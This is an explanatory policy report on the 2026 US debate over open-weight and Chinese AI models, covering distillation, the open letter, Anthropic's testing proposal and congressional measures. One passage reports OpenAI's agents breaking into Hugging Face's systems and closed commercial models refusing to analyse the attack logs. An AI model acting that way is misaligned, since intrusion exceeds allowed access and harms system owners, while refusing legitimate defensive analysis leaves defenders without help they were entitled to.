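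Officials had considered four measures in 2025. The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which restricts trade with the organisations on it, and drafted rules against Chinese open models under its powers to protect supply chains. Two security offices considered a public warning. The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared stifling innovation stopped all four measures, but some of those officials had left by 2026, and colleagues more concerned with national security had gained influence.

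### Distillation and the accusation of copying

The administration publicly complained that Moonshot had copied an American model by distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The developer doesn't need the strong model's weights, so anyone who can use a closed model can try to distil it. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but the dispute is about distilling a competitor's model in breach of its terms of service.

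Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable in this way. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), he called ordinary distillation vital to open innovation and objected only to covert copying on an industrial scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) reports that he also told Fox Business that officials had found watermarks from American models in Chinese systems. A watermark is a hidden pattern that identifies the model that wrote a text. Finding one would suggest that a developer had trained on American models' output, but it would not show how the developer got that output, because text written by American models is all over the internet.

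Better evidence of misconduct came later. In September, three US security agencies issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of industrial-scale distillation, The Next Web reported. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes federal findings that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI have reported such attacks, according to the America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*.

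Unauthorised distillation is difficult to stop. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told PBS in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* that separating it from legitimate requests would be like looking for needles in "an enormous haystack". Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described a different worry among defenders of open models. If the government treats distillation as theft, it may restrict models that companies developed independently, since an honest developer would struggle to prove where every sentence of its training data came from.

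### The open letter of 24 July

Nvidia and 24 other organisations replied with *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which Nvidia and Microsoft published on their websites. The signatories did not mention China. They compared open models to the open-source software that runs most of the internet, and argued that open weights let a hospital or small business choose a model that suits the job and its budget, keep control of its data and avoid depending on one supplier.

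They also argued that open models help safety, because attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need models of similar ability that they can run themselves. They said closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". In a recent example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Commercial closed models refused to analyse the attack logs for security reasons, so Hugging Face used open models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

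The signatories asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, pay for shared datasets and tests, and avoid "premature restrictions". They wanted it to deal with unlawful copying through targeted legal and commercial measures, without restricting distillation itself.

| Type of organisation | First 25 signatories | What they stand to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | Nvidia, Dell | More demand for hardware |
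| Cloud services and business software | Microsoft, IBM, Box, ServiceNow, Telnyx | Cheap models to build on or host |
| Model developers | Meta, Mistral, Black Forest Labs, Arcee AI, Reflection | Freedom to keep publishing weights |
| AI products | Perplexity, Replit | Lower costs and more control |
| Security and data analysis | CrowdStrike, Palantir | Models they can run on customers' own machines |
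| Investors | Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital, Y Combinator | Start-ups that need not train their own models |
| Hosting and ranking models | Hugging Face, Arena | More models and users |
| Non-profits and industry groups | Mozilla, the Linux Foundation, American Innovators Network | Little directly, though some of their backers or members gain |
| Mining | Mariana Minerals | Cheaper software |

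PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* (2026) counted 77 signatories to the letter by 27 July. Google and OpenAI had joined over the weekend, although both sell mostly closed models. The list Microsoft published in August included Amazon, Intel and Uber, but not Anthropic, the Center for AI Safety, Encode or the Future of Life Institute.

OpenAI's signature is the hardest to interpret. Days earlier, it had joined Anthropic in warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, though its spokesperson also said that Chinese advances were "not an argument against openness". The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calling open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models, which is also a fair description of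 OpenAI's commercial problem with them.

*Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) suggests that OpenAI was more worried about the government deciding which models companies may sell. The company had worked "very closely with the government" before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in June, soon after Anthropic had to withdraw two models. OpenAI also gave up little by signing, because the letter does not commit anyone to publish weights.

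Forlini doubts that any of the companies acted on principle alone. Michele Catasta, the president of Replit, which sells AI coding tools, said that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure". Nvidia also has a longer-term reason, because OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on its chips, which could leave companies that run open models as its main customers.

### Anthropic's reply

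On 27 July Anthropic published a response in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied wanting a ban. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States has and use them for military dominance or repression. That danger hardly depends on whether the weights are public. He suggested that the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret for its army.

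His second fear is that criminals will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, or that the models will behave dangerously. He thinks open models may carry more of this risk than closed ones. But banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not reduce this risk, because the people he worries about are unlikely to run legitimate American businesses.

Amodei asked for three things instead:

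- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling. China makes too few chips to overtake American developers without them, he argued.
- It should act against industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese developers get within a few months of the American frontier with far fewer chips than they would otherwise need.
- All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should go through mandatory safety testing before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

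He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control, but he did not agree that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His counterexample was biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while making and distributing a vaccine takes years even when everything goes well.

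All three measures would help Anthropic commercially, partly by slowing its Chinese competitors. A crackdown on distillation would also protect the answers it sells, and a large laboratory that already tests its models could absorb the cost of mandatory tests. Amodei rejected a ban on Chinese models, though, even if a ban would probably have helped the company more directly. Axios quoted an unnamed source who said that every few months leading laboratories "or their allies" brought officials an idea for banning open models. The source did not name the laboratories, and Amodei's denial covers only Anthropic.

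### Whether mandatory testing is a ban in practice

By the end of July, Anthropic and the companies that signed the letter all opposed a ban on open models, while the main frontier-safety non-profits had mostly stayed neutral. The signatories had also asked for "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation", but not for a law requiring it before release. They still disagreed with Amodei about whether such a law would stop companies from publishing their best models.

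Opponents of mandatory testing have good reasons to think it would put open models at a disadvantage. An open model would have to pass without its safeguards, since users can remove them. Closed models could keep improving behind filters while open ones stayed at the last level the testers thought harmless, and the gap would grow every year. Limiting a model's hacking ability would probably also limit its programming ability, which many customers want.

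Whoever wrote the test would also have great power over the market. In July the government had no detailed safety standards even for American models. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, warned of regulatory capture, in which large companies shape rules that keep out competitors. In *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya found the cybersecurity concerns credible, but thought that restricting access might favour large AI companies and would not stop sophisticated attackers.

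An American rule would bind American developers first, while Chinese developers could keep publishing. An August essay in Just Security argued that shutting down American open releases would push governments, universities and start-ups around the world towards Chinese models. Amodei accepts part of this argument. He wrote that testing would have to be global to work, and that China might agree to it because it has no interest in biological attacks either.

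Supporters of testing argue that a ban assumes open models are too dangerous. Amodei thinks the size of the risk "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". Most open models would fall below the threshold for testing. A developer whose model failed could try to fix it, for instance by filtering the training data as EleutherAI did. Amodei also mentioned research by Anthropic and AE Studio on "modular" training, which may make open models safer.

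Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls bans on open models "a terrible idea" but argues that their developers should still have to reduce risk. It treats publishing the weights as a separate business decision that should not excuse a developer from dealing with foreseeable harm. If a model really could help someone start a pandemic, the risk review would be meant to stop its publication, and a closed model that gave customers the same help should also fail.

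Amodei did not say what would happen to a model that failed, and much depends on the answer. The rule would ban publishing some of the most capable models if the government could forbid release, but not if the developer only had to publish the results and explain its decision. If it is a ban, its supporters should defend it as one. Anthropic has backed something close to the lighter version in Massachusetts. Axios reported that it endorsed a bill there requiring independent tests every six months, with public findings and penalties for companies that did not comply. OpenAI endorsed a weaker bill.

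Even the stronger version could be narrow. Kimi K3 never produced the most serious kind of exploit in the joint British and American test, so a rule aimed at that ability would probably have allowed it. The same rule would probably have blocked GLM-5.3, whose weights came out weeks later. But both models are Chinese, so the United States could have controlled only what Americans did with them.

### National-security officials as a third party

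The officials and members of Congress who wanted restrictions belonged to neither coalition. They worry mainly that the models are Chinese, while the frontier-safety coalition worries about what a model can do, whoever made it.

Their reasons include political influence and data. In April 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China wrote to Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen model for customer service. The first risk they listed was that Chinese models manipulate and suppress information. An earlier report by the Select Committee accused DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to China. That concern applies much more to DeepSeek's own service than to its open weights, because a company can run the model on its own computers without sending data to anyone. Nvidia's Jensen Huang called claims of hidden backdoors in Chinese models a misconception.

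Another concern is economic dependence. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes open models as part of an industrial strategy in which cheap AI spreads through Chinese factories and produces data that improves later models. In their November report, House chairmen Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar compared the models to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap. Congress later paid $5 billion to remove and replace such equipment. The chairmen also noted that China's State Council had called for an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", and that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

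The comparison with Huawei has limits. Downloaded weights keep working whatever Beijing decides, so a Chinese developer can withhold its next model but not the current one. The chairmen themselves wrote that replacing a model can take months, while replacing Huawei equipment took years. Their point about tracing models is stronger, since a company can rename and adapt a downloaded model until its customers don't know where it came from.

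Hacking is one fear the officials share with the frontier-safety coalition. The chairmen cited GLM-5.3 and a series of breaches at South Korean banks that public reports linked to an attack tool running on a DeepSeek model. But they want to respond by helping American companies publish more open models, with access to federal computing power and government agencies as customers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. This would not reassure people who worry that published weights can't be recalled, because American weights can't be recalled either. The open-AI coalition had asked for much the same help in July, so it agrees with the chairmen about American models, though it disagrees with them about Chinese ones.

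The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, came closer to the frontier-safety approach in June. It recommended judging Chinese systems by what they can do as well as by how far they trail American ones, and having the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each advanced Chinese release (CNAS, 2026).

### Export controls after publication

Export controls work best when a supplier can refuse customers. The Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic only required a licence for giving foreigners access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. But the company could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, as Khawam recounts. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The episode showed that a government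 can quickly shut off a hosted model, but that doing so can also cut off users the order did not target.

No one controls access to model weights once they are published. The Biden administration's January 2025 rule on exporting model weights excluded those that were already public, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes. According to an essay in Just Security, extending the controls to public weights would require developers to check who their users were, and a model that people can download only after an identity check is no longer open. The controls would also do little about misuse inside the United States.

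American export rules are an even worse fit for Chinese models, because those models are coming into the country. Z.ai was already on the Entity List when it published GLM-5.3, and anyone could still download the model. Amodei prefers controls on chips because they take effect before a model exists, but they cannot affect models that Chinese companies have already trained.

### A safe harbour for American open models

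The leading American laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against distillation and other security threats. In October the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposed in *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) that this protection go only to laboratories that published capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations. Companies could then plan around American releases, and competition between firms hosting the models would push prices down towards the cost of computing.

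This safe harbour differs from the one researchers have sought, which would protect people who test models. It is one of the few proposals that offers both coalitions something they want, because it combines open release with outside evaluation. But it would let the largest laboratories cooperate more closely, which some advocates of open AI would dislike, and it would reopen the July disagreement over testing. A laboratory whose best models kept failing the evaluations could publish little and still keep the legal protection, so the safe harbour would need a rule about how old or weak the published models could be.

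### The House chairmen's November proposals

Garbarino and Moolenaar published their report on 20 November, after a seven-month investigation of Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Their 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative, systematic evaluation of Chinese models, and a ban on using Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

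The ban would be much narrower than the one the July signatories feared, because a company with no federal contracts or sensitive infrastructure could keep using Qwen or Kimi. But a contractor that could not easily separate its government work from the rest might drop Chinese models everywhere, and its suppliers might have to do the same. A contractor could also use a Chinese model without choosing one, by buying a product built on it. Anysphere, for example, had acknowledged that one of its products was based on a Moonshot model. The chairmen therefore also want an AI bill of materials, a list of the components inside a product.

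Such a rule would address the chairmen's fears about dependence and hidden influence reasonably well, but it would not stop a criminal from downloading GLM-5.3. Companies would also still have reason to use Chinese models, which the chairmen acknowledged were cheaper and more customisable in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026). In October the three most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese.

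### What the government had adopted by early December

The administration's main decision, in August, largely favoured open models. Under its framework, companies can voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release. The text, which the White House did not plan to publish, states that nothing in it restricts open models once developers have released them, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The framework therefore did not settle whether to restrict Chinese models or make testing mandatory.

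Officials then looked for a way to discourage the use of Chinese models without banning it. In November Reuters reported, in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. Shortly after the report, Trump met Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Shenzhen and spoke warmly about China, which made harsher measures less likely in the short term.

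Congress had not passed a ban either, and American companies could still download and use Kimi K3. A bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones had advanced by September (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI*, 2026). The chairmen's restriction on federal contractors and the Manhattan Institute's safe harbour were still proposals. On 2 December the software trade association BSA was again urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026).
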